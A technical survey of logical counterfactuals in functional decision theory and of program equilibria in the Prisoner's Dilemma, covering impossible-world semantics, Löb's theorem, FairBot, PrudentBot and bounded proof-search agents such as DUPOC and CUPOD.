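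In the case of the copy, either of two impossible worlds could be the closest. In one, $F(x)$ is "defect" and both players defect. In the other, $F(x)$ is "defect" but the copy still cooperates, as it actually does. The first preserves the rule that a machine does what its program returns, and ranking it closer gives the functional theorist's answer. The second preserves more of the particular facts, and ranking it closer gives the causal theorist's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what makes one impossible world closer than another among the open questions. So far, a similarity ordering can represent the answer a decision theorist wants, but it gives no independent reason for that answer.

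Huang and Wen's logic separates "logic-normal" worlds, where classical logic holds, from "anti-logical" worlds, where any collection of sentences may be true. Some logic-normal worlds are still impossible for non-logical reasons. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but one can suppose that it had 50 and reason classically about whether it would still be a metal. In an anti-logical world, "A" can be true while "A or B" is false. A selection function picks the worlds that matter for each "if" part, and it picks only logic-normal worlds when the "if" part is logically possible. In an extended version of the logic, it must pick at least one world, so no counterpossible is true merely because there were no worlds to check.

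A world where $F(x)$ is "defect" could be anti-logical or logic-normal. If it is anti-logical, nothing follows about the copy, even if the copy also runs $F$ on $x$. If it is logic-normal, and the copy still does whatever $F$ returns, then the copy defects. But the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of $F$ together imply that $F(x)$ is "cooperate", so an axiom or part of the definition must fail in that logic-normal world. The selection function would have to determine which one fails, and Huang and Wen take that function as given, so their logic shows only which inferences are safe once the function has been specified.

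### Graphs with nodes for mathematical facts

Jonathan Schaffer, Alastair Wilson and other philosophers let some variables in a causal diagram stand for necessary truths, much as Yudkowsky added a variable for the result of a computation. Setting $F(x)$ to "defect" in such a diagram makes both players defect, which is the answer the functional theorist wants. The diagram leaves out the axioms that would contradict the new value, so no contradiction arises.

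Soares and Fallenstein tried to turn this method into a complete decision rule. Their agent has a probabilistic graph of the world in which one node stands for the agent's own algorithm. Like a timeless agent, it sets that node to each available action in turn and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples is an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want, the opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm and on a random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's choice. The graph gives the same values as the evidential formula with $q=0.8$, 1.4 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. The calculation is trivial once the graph exists, but they could not say how an agent would build it. An accurate model of the world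 describes transistors or molecules. The agent would have to simplify that model until a single node represented its algorithm. It would also have to recognise the algorithm elsewhere, perhaps in another programming language, which is a separate problem.

Soares and Fallenstein got stuck again on how to carry a change through the graph. An opponent whose program is "do what the agent does 80% of the time" refers to the agent's algorithm, so a change in the algorithm clearly affects it. But if the opponent acts on its own imperfect model of the agent, its program may never mention the agent's algorithm, even though the two outputs are correlated. Whether the opponent's output should change depends on how changing one logical fact affects another, which is what the graph was meant to explain. They turned next to searching for proofs about what each action implies, which also fails, because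 some proofs are misleading.

It would help if an agent could learn the graph from data. Statisticians have methods for inferring causal structure from observations, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such methods for logical dependence. Causal methods rely on variation. For example, a statistician can compare people who smoke with people who don't and look at what else differs between them. There is no such variation in $F(x)$, which has the same value every time anyone computes it.

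*Operationalizing FDT* tries to get the missing variation from the agent's uncertainty. An agent with limited computing power is unsure of many mathematical facts, so it can assign them joint probabilities. Some facts will be independent of each other given a third, and statisticians use patterns of this kind to infer causal graphs. However, the patterns disappear as the agent learns the facts, because something that is certain can't correlate with anything. The agent would need a way to forget what it has worked out or return to an earlier state of belief.

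The post suggests that the state of ignorance could be an earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It also suggests a test that needs no forgetting. Very roughly, two facts are dependent under this test if a proof of one would help in writing a proof of the other.

*Operationalizing FDT* also includes forgetting in its proposed definition of the logical "do". In ordinary causal reasoning, the effects of an act lie in the future, so the agent cannot have observed them yet. But the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker, once in the city, has already observed the rescue, which depends on whether the traveller's procedure pays. To recommend paying, the operation has to cut the arrows into the procedure's node, erase the values of everything downstream, and only then set the output. The paper's best formulation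 still relies on intuition at one step.

Kocurek doubts that any one graph or similarity ordering works everywhere. He suggests tailoring them to particular applications, or letting artificial agents learn which ones earn the most utility over a range of typical problems. That might produce agents that do well, but as he says, an account of how an agent should assess these probabilities would be more satisfying.

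### Conditioning on what the agent does not know

Dai's preferred approach, conditioning on a statement such as "this code returns 'defect'", also depends on the agent not knowing the output. Suppose the agent hasn't worked out $F(x)$, gives "cooperate" and "defect" a probability of one half each, and is certain that its copy also runs $F$ on $x$. It then assigns a probability of one half to both cooperating, one half to both defecting, and zero to a mixed outcome. The copy defects with probability 1 given that $F(x)$ is "defect". The agent doesn't need impossible worlds, because as far as it knows either output could be the real one.

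The calculation fails if the agent learns that $F(x)$ is "cooperate", because "defect" then has probability zero and a probability conditional on it is undefined. The agent could deliberately keep a little uncertainty, but Soares and Fallenstein describe how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a ray that struck only the agent's machine would leave the copy cooperating, so an agent that conditioned on its own act could value defecting at nearly 3. In both cases, the small remaining probability reflects ways the agent might take the action by accident.

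If conditioning works only while the agent is ignorant, counterfactuals of this kind may be about the agent's ignorance. The forum post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* argues for this view with a game. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Player 2 hears either that the two choices will inevitably match or that Player 1 will definitely choose A. Player 2 chooses A after either message, so both messages are true.

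The two situations are physically the same except for the message. Yet Player 2 treats Player 1's choice as varying with its own after hearing that the choices will match, and as fixed after hearing that Player 1 will choose A. The author concludes that the counterfactuals reflect Player 2's state of knowledge. If Player 2 heard both messages, only choosing A would be consistent with them, so it would have no alternatives to compare.

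The game suits the argument because A is best whichever message Player 2 hears. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the messages would lead to different choices. An agent that hears "your copy will choose as you do" compares 2 with 0 and cooperates. An agent that hears "your copy will cooperate", and treats this as fixed, compares 2 with 3 and defects. If the copy has heard the same message, it defects too, so nobody could truthfully give that message to both of them. What such an agent can learn about its copy depends on what it would do after learning it, and this seems to be a fact about its procedure, regardless of what anyone knows.

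A comment under the post makes the related objection that guaranteeing the choices match removes some of the game's possible outcomes, so a player who accepts the guarantee is playing a different game. Another comment grants that counterfactuals depend on knowledge, but points out that once we know what an agent will decide, we can ask which decision is best only by constructing a situation that leaves out that knowledge. *Operationalizing FDT* requires the same forgetting.

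Barbara Vetter has defended a similar idea in philosophy. Suppose investigators have narrowed the possible assassins of President Kennedy to Oswald and Jones. Given that evidence, they can reasonably say, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones," even if Jones never planned to shoot. Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be more than trivially true only when people read them in this evidential way. A decision theorist who agreed could accept the standard account of the non-evidential reading and avoid relying on that reading.

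A limited reasoner might also avoid contradiction by stopping early. A recent forum post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, proposes an agent that starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends. It departs from that choice only if it finds a process in the world that probably matches its own decision process, and if it can gain by treating the two outputs as one. If the agent supposes that it returns something it won't, it reaches a contradiction only by reasoning far enough, and its fixed methods are meant to stop it before then. The post calls this an "epistemic fix" and acknowledges its limits. A predictor that rewarded the agent for choosing its second-best option would defeat this approach.

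### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek favours an account, developed with Ethan Jerzak, on which the "if" part of a counterpossible changes how the words in it are interpreted. To judge "if $F(x)$ were 'defect', the copy would defect", one looks for combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" part true. On one such interpretation, "$F$" might name a different function that returns "defect" on $x$. If "both machines run $F$" has to remain true, both machines run a program that defects in every remaining world, so the sentence is true. If the copy's actual behaviour has to remain the same, the copy no longer runs what "$F$" now names, and the sentence is false.

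This account gives some idea of how people could know counterpossibles, since they are used to considering what words might have meant. However, there are a great many interpretations to choose from. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

- The supposition could be literal, with no change in meaning. Subtracting then gives 0 ≠ 0, and no number equals itself.
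- Addition could have an exception for this one pair of numbers.
- The plus sign could stand for another operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" could name a different number.
- Numerals to the right of the equals sign could be in base 16, so that "7336" means 29,494.

The same choice arises for a decision procedure. Supposing that $F$ defects could mean that $F$ has an exception for this one input, that it reasons differently in general, or that "$F$" refers to something else. Each interpretation would have different consequences for a counterpart that runs $F$ on some other input. Kocurek concedes that context must determine which interpretations are reasonable and that, in a sense, the problem remains.

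### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Even with the right counterpossibles, the agent needs probabilities to calculate an expected utility. Schwarz doubts that supposing something impossible leaves the agent with any. It should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, or, as he says, "all bets are off". But arithmetic implies that $F(x)$ is not "defect". If $P^*$ is the agent's probability function under the supposition that $F(x)$ is "defect", then

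$$P^*(F(x)=\text{defect})=1\quad\text{and}\quad P^*(F(x)\neq\text{defect})=1$$

The first follows from the supposition and the second from arithmetic, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. An agent that also gave a weight of 1 to both "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects" would value defecting at 3 + 0 = 3 and prefer it to mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preferences. The problem also casts doubt on this claim, because Joyce's theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

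Kocurek replies that the objection confuses the agent's logical vocabulary with the theorist's. Some logicians, called intuitionists, do not accept that every statement is either true or false. A classical theorist can still describe an intuitionist's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as the theorist doesn't read the intuitionist's "not" as classical negation. Kocurek writes $\neg$ and $\wedge$ for "not" and "and" as the agent understands them, and $-$ and $\cap$ for the theorist's classical versions. Under the supposition that some statement $A$ is both true and false,

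$$P^*(A\wedge\neg A)=1\quad\text{but}\quad P^*(A\cap -A)=0$$

The probability axioms concern only the classical symbols, and they still hold.

This reply seems to answer the objection that a counterpossible supposition must be incoherent. Applied to Schwarz's version, it means that the agent stays certain of arithmetic as the theorist states it, while "$F(x)$ is 'defect'" takes on a meaning that arithmetic does not rule out. But many probability assignments satisfy the axioms, including some on which the copy cooperates when $F$ defects, and the reply doesn't help the agent choose between them.

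Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose $F$ returns one output in this problem and another in an unrelated problem. If the agent lets the second output vary when it imagines changing the first, it might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. A theory that selects whole policies avoids this, but it still needs an account of what other agents' procedures would do if the policy were different.

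### Agents that do not know their own procedure

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible at all. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who defects in this situation", which is false but might have been true. Kocurek develops this thought into an argument:

1. Functional decision theory tells an agent to suppose that its decision procedure returns a given output.
2. What a particular function returns is a mathematical fact. If "my procedure" names the function that the agent actually runs, then supposing a different output is supposing something impossible.
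3. "My procedure" can also mean whatever procedure the agent turns out to have. The agent might have had a different one, so on this reading the supposition is an ordinary possibility.
4. An agent that doesn't know which function it runs should allow for this uncertainty when it calculates expected utilities, and only the second reading does so.
5. Most people do not know which function describes their decision-making.

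Most people can therefore use the theory without counterpossibles. "The number of planets" has two readings in the same way. There could have been nine planets, although the number eight could not have been nine. Kocurek thinks the descriptive reading arguably still gives the answers functional theorists want in standard cases, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion.

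The two readings give the same results, given some modest assumptions, for an agent that satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let $\hat F$ stand for whatever procedure the agent has and $F$ for the function it actually runs. The condition is

$$P(\hat F=F\ \text{ if }\ \hat F\text{ returns }a)=P(\hat F=F\ \text{ if }\ F\text{ returns }a)=1$$

In words, the agent is certain that it would still run $F$, whatever output it supposes. Kocurek thinks this could hold for a person who had learned their own algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or for a decision theorist with complete faith in one theory. He considers this assumption more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

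But an agent can read its own code without satisfying Counterfactual Robustness. Reading the code makes it certain that it runs $F$, while the condition concerns what it would run if the output were different. Someone who is certain that she came by train doesn't think she would still have been on the train if she had driven. Likewise, an agent can know that it runs $F$, work out that $F$ cooperates, and conclude that if it had defected, it would have been running a different program. On Nolan's condition this conclusion is right, since a possible world where the agent runs another program is closer than an impossible one where $F$ defects. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates Nolan's condition. To satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, an agent has to know its code and also hold it fixed when it imagines other outputs.

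*Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on why an agent should do this. They say the agent cannot just imagine running a different function, but must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts something different. How much this matters depends on where the counterpart gets its information. If the agent had run a different program, a predictor that scans whatever program the agent runs would have scanned that one, so the descriptive reading is enough. With a copy, it depends on when the agent imagines the difference arising. If the agent's program was different before the copying, the copy's was too, but if it changed afterwards, the copy still runs $F$ and the agent should defect.

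The descriptive reading does not help the functional theorist at all if another team wrote the counterpart independently and it happens to compute the same function. No change to the agent's program could have changed the counterpart's, so the agent would have to treat the counterpart's choice as fixed and defect, whereas Dai's theory and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating. Kocurek's argument therefore removes the need for counterpossibles where the counterpart's information comes from the agent's own program, but not where two programs agree only because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced subjunctive dependence for the latter cases.

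A program that holds its code fixed may still be able to check the supposition for itself. The forum thread *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto about a version of Counterfactual Mugging that replaces the coin with a fact about whether a number is even or odd. The predictor can simulate the agent and tell it that the number is even to find out what it would do in that case. But the simulated agent may calculate the answer itself and discover that the predictor is lying. The predictor would then have to alter the part of the agent's computation that calculates the answer, and Soto sees no principled way to identify that part. Another participant in the thread replies that some part of the computation must be calculating the answer, so the question makes sense even if nobody can answer it in practice. A program that runs its own code to find out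 what $F(x)$ is raises the same difficulty, except that the calculation to alter is the program's own decision.

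## Cooperation by proof between programs that read each other

An agent that can read its counterpart's program can try to prove that the counterpart will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds a proof. It needs no account of counterpossibles, because it reasons only about what the two programs actually do and does not have to imagine its own procedure returning an output that it will not return. But its rule for acting is fixed in advance, so the payoffs matter only to whoever chooses the program.

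### Program games

In a program game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other program's text and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs for those two moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

In the 1980s, the economist Ken Binmore proposed modelling rational players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. He still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each found a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own,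 and otherwise defects. A standard programming technique called quining lets it contain its own text.

Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 0, because the opposing CliqueBot defects, so neither player gains by switching. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a program that always defects gives the other player no reason to cooperate.

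Matching texts can support many other outcomes. Suppose both players submit a program that defects against anything but a copy of itself. When it meets a copy, it always cooperates if it is playing for player 2, and cooperates with probability one half if it is playing for player 1. Player 1 then expects 2.5 and player 2 expects 0.5. Neither can do better by switching, because any other program would get at most 0. In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved a general result of this kind, the commitment folk theorem. They showed that when players can make commitments conditional on each other's commitments, there is an equilibrium for every pair of payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that guarantee is 0. Programs that read each other can therefore reach very unequal bargains as well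 as mutual cooperation.

A practical weakness of CliqueBot is that it defects against programs that follow the same rule but have different text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of one player adding a comment to CliqueBot, which is a note that the computer ignores. The two players' texts then no longer match, so both programs defect. They also defect if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A player could give the program a list of acceptable counterparts, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

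### Proof systems and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would respond to what its counterpart does, regardless of how the counterpart is written. It could run the counterpart's code, but two programs that simply run each other never finish. It could instead look for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate.

A formal proof system has a precise language, a list of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its sentences are about addition and multiplication, but logicians can assign a number to every program, sentence and proof, and so translate claims about these things into claims about numbers. PA therefore has a sentence that means "program $X$ cooperates with program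 $Y$". For any sentence $A$, it also has a sentence that means "there is a proof of $A$ in PA", written $\Box A$. A system is sound if everything it proves is true.

One might expect PA to prove $\Box A\to A$, "if $A$ is provable, then it is true", for every sentence $A$. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it can't unless it proves everything:

$$\text{If PA}\vdash \Box A\to A,\ \text{then PA}\vdash A$$

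The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Let $A$ be $0=1$. If PA proved "if $0=1$ is provable, then $0=1$", it would also prove $0=1$. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that $0=1$ is unprovable, and so it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which matters for PrudentBot below.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians know how to construct a sentence $\Psi$ for which PA proves

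$$\Psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\Psi\to A)$$

Roughly, $\Psi$ reads "if this sentence is provable, then $A$". Assume that PA proves $\Box A\to A$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If $\Psi$ has a proof, then so does $\Box\Psi\to A$, because PA proves the two equivalent.
2. If $\Psi$ has a proof, PA can verify that proof, so $\Box\Psi$ has a proof too.
3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of $A$. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\Psi\to\Box A$.
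4. By assumption PA proves $\Box A\to A$, so it proves $\Box\Psi\to A$.
5. The sentence $\Box\Psi\to A$ is equivalent to $\Psi$, so PA proves $\Psi$.
6. Since PA proves $\Psi$, it also proves $\Box\Psi$, and therefore $A$ by step 4.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. It cites the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that such a cure is bound to work.

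### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its counterpart cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent at first. If both cooperate, the sentences they try to prove are true, and if both defect, those sentences are false and the searches rightly fail.

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that treats the two FairBots as separately written programs. Let $A$ be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and $B$ be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

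1. $\Box A\to B$ and $\Box B\to A$. This is how the programs work, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B)$. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can turn it into a proof of either one.
4. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
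5. $A\wedge B$. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed and each player gets 2. The programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default.

Only line 1 depends on how the programs work, so the same argument covers any two programs for which PA can prove line 1, whatever languages they are written in. The programs may search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument. Cooperation therefore extends beyond exact copies and programs that compute the same function, because two programs can satisfy line 1 and still treat other programs differently.

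FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that its counterpart cooperates, so if PA is sound, the counterpart does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets −1, and its counterpart never gets 3. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, and FairBot itself gets 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

Critch considers the causal theorist's objection that either FairBot could gain by defecting, because its move has no effect on the other's. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. A causal theorist can accept this when choosing which program to submit, because the submitted text influences the counterpart's move. Any disagreement is about what a program should return after the counterpart has read it.

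### PrudentBot and the unconditional cooperator

CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 2, although it would have gotten 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and defend that view with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be set so that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and spread it in return. Many things are unconditional cooperators in this thin sense. If the agent cares about its counterpart's welfare, the payoffs should already reflect that.

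PrudentBot, their improved program, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the counterpart defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so there is no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot.

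FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. FairBot defects because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof that FairBot defects must show that no such PA proof exists. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that PA has no such proof therefore amounts to showing that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

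Once FairBot has passed this test, only the other remains. PA can verify that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA therefore proves that if there is a PA proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, then PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. Together with FairBot's rule, this gives line 1 of the FairBot argument, and the remaining lines follow. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

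Using PA+1 for both tests would not help. Proving that such a program defects against DefectBot would require proving that it finds no proof in PA+1 that DefectBot cooperates. That would establish the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. Two copies of this program would therefore fail each other's tests and defect. The DefectBot test has to use the stronger system, and making that system stronger still would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs.

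The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that no simpler program can do as well as PrudentBot if its moves depend only on what PA can prove about the counterpart's move against it. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both. To distinguish them, its moves must depend on what PA can prove about the counterpart's move against some other program.

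No program, including PrudentBot, can do best against every counterpart. For any program, one can write a counterpart that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. A less contrived example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA proves would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they could not find a formal definition of "best" that captures this intuition.

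### Proof searches that stop

A computer could not run FairBot exactly as described, because its search would never end if there were no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as formulas about what is provable. Critch's version searches only for proofs of at most $k$ characters, and Critch and colleagues later named it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC checks the strings up to that length in alphabetical order, looking for a proof that the counterpart cooperates with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

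With a proof limit of ten characters, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, because a proof that CooperateBot cooperates doesn't fit in that space. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

The outcome is less obvious when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each program will cooperate only if it proves that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other has found a proof about it, and so on. A proof that worked through all these levels would be infinitely long, so it would exceed any length limit. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and roughly 95% concluded that both programs would fail to find a proof and defect.

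In fact both cooperate when $k$ is large enough. Let $S$ be the proof system that the programs use, let $p(k)$ be "DUPOC with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy", and let $\Box_k A$ mean that $A$ has a proof in $S$ of at most $k$ characters. From the program's code, $S$ can prove

$$\forall k:\ \Box_k\,p(k)\to p(k)$$

since DUPOC cooperates if such a proof exists. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that applies to statements of this kind. If $S$ proves the line above, then there is a threshold $k_2$ such that $S$ also proves

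$$\forall k>k_2:\ p(k)$$

The proof follows the same steps as before, but with proof lengths tracked. The self-referential sentence is now roughly "if this sentence has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$", where $g(k)$ grows faster than the logarithm of $k$ but more slowly than $k$. This gives a single proof, of some fixed length $N$, that covers every limit above the threshold. A proof for one particular limit $k$ needs only a few more lines that mention $k$, and writing $k$ takes about $\log k$ characters. For large enough $k$, the whole proof is shorter than $k$ characters, so the search finds it.

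The proof first shows that any short enough proof of cooperation would make both programs cooperate. The self-referential sentence then turns this conditional into a proof that they do cooperate. DUPOC avoids the regress because the proof never works through the levels of one program reasoning about the other.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within its limit, and the limits are large enough. Each program must also allow longer proofs for counterparts with longer code. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic variant, which cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with at least that probability. If $q$ is at least one half and the limit is large enough, two copies of this variant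 both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$.

If a counterpart's code is too tangled for a proof of length $k$, DUPOC defects even when the counterpart will cooperate. Searching strings in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but the theorem does not depend on the search order. If the programmers put the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs find it almost at once. This requires the programmers to know in advance what sort of counterpart to expect, though much less exactly than with CliqueBot.

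DUPOC has a mirror image called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". For large $k$, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator, which makes it seem the friendlier program. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with $p(k)$ now standing for "CUPOD with limit $k$ defects against its copy". A short proof of defection would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

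### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two programs meet, but they could not prove it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in one program's code gives the other's, but a proof based on this symmetry would also need the proof system that both programs use to treat the two words alike. It might not, since a sentence about cooperation could have a proof just within the length limit while the corresponding sentence about defection needs a slightly longer one.

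Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) by designing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. They add an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They also add the same axiom with the symbols exchanged, and they measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

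When DUPOC and CUPOD play each other with the same limit, DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Swapping the two actions turns each statement into the other, so the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, because everything the system proves is true. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action: DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. Unlike the results for two copies, this holds however small the limit is.

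Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. The project runs to about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote in about two months under the authors' direction. Readers who trust Lean's core and an existing library of logic need to inspect only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on how long a proof the system needs to confirm that another proof exists, a length Critch had only estimated. Critch and colleagues assumed that this length grows in proportion to the proof being confirmed. Duclaux and colleagues proved only a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough because the bounded Löb argument applies it only to proofs that are tiny compared with $k$. They also found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' examples,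 in which a program tests a conditional about its own action.

### When nobody can tell whether a search succeeds

Duclaux and colleagues have not determined the outcome of some pairings, although they know exactly how each program works. One is DUPOC against CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its counterpart is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so this search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate too if it can prove this, but to do so it has to prove within $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols finds nothing.

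Duclaux and colleagues show that when a limited search for a proof fails, a proof of that failure can't always fit within the same limit. They consider a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. So it finds nothing and defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof within the limit. If every failed search had a short enough proof of its failure, the program could have used that proof to prove that it would defect.

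For CupodTrollBot, the difficulty is an open problem in logic. For any number $n$, the system can prove that no proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction, because this takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof must have at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols, for some $\epsilon$ above zero, but nobody knows whether one of about $n$ symbols exists. If DUPOC's search succeeds against CupodTrollBot, a proof of about $n$ symbols exists. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give both possible outcomes: both programs cooperate if the search succeeds, and DUPOC exploits CupodTrollBot if it fails. Of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs, they settled 69 and left nine in this conditional form.

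The same difficulty affects a bounded PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the limit $k$ for both tests, and it still defects against CooperateBot. Whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on whether $k$ is large enough for a proof that a search failed. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for one test. For a bounded program, the closest substitute would be a larger limit on that test.

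### Which programs survive

The folk theorem allows many equilibria, so the existence of a cooperative one does not mean that players will end up there. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a set of eight programs and the same payoffs used here. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their counterpart against test programs and respond to what it does:

- TitForTatBot copies whatever the counterpart does against CooperateBot.
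- DBot does the opposite of what the counterpart does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the counterpart cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the counterpart cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

A player may also choose among the programs at random, which gives infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the 21 "extreme" ones, in three groups. All the others can be built by mixing these.

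| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |
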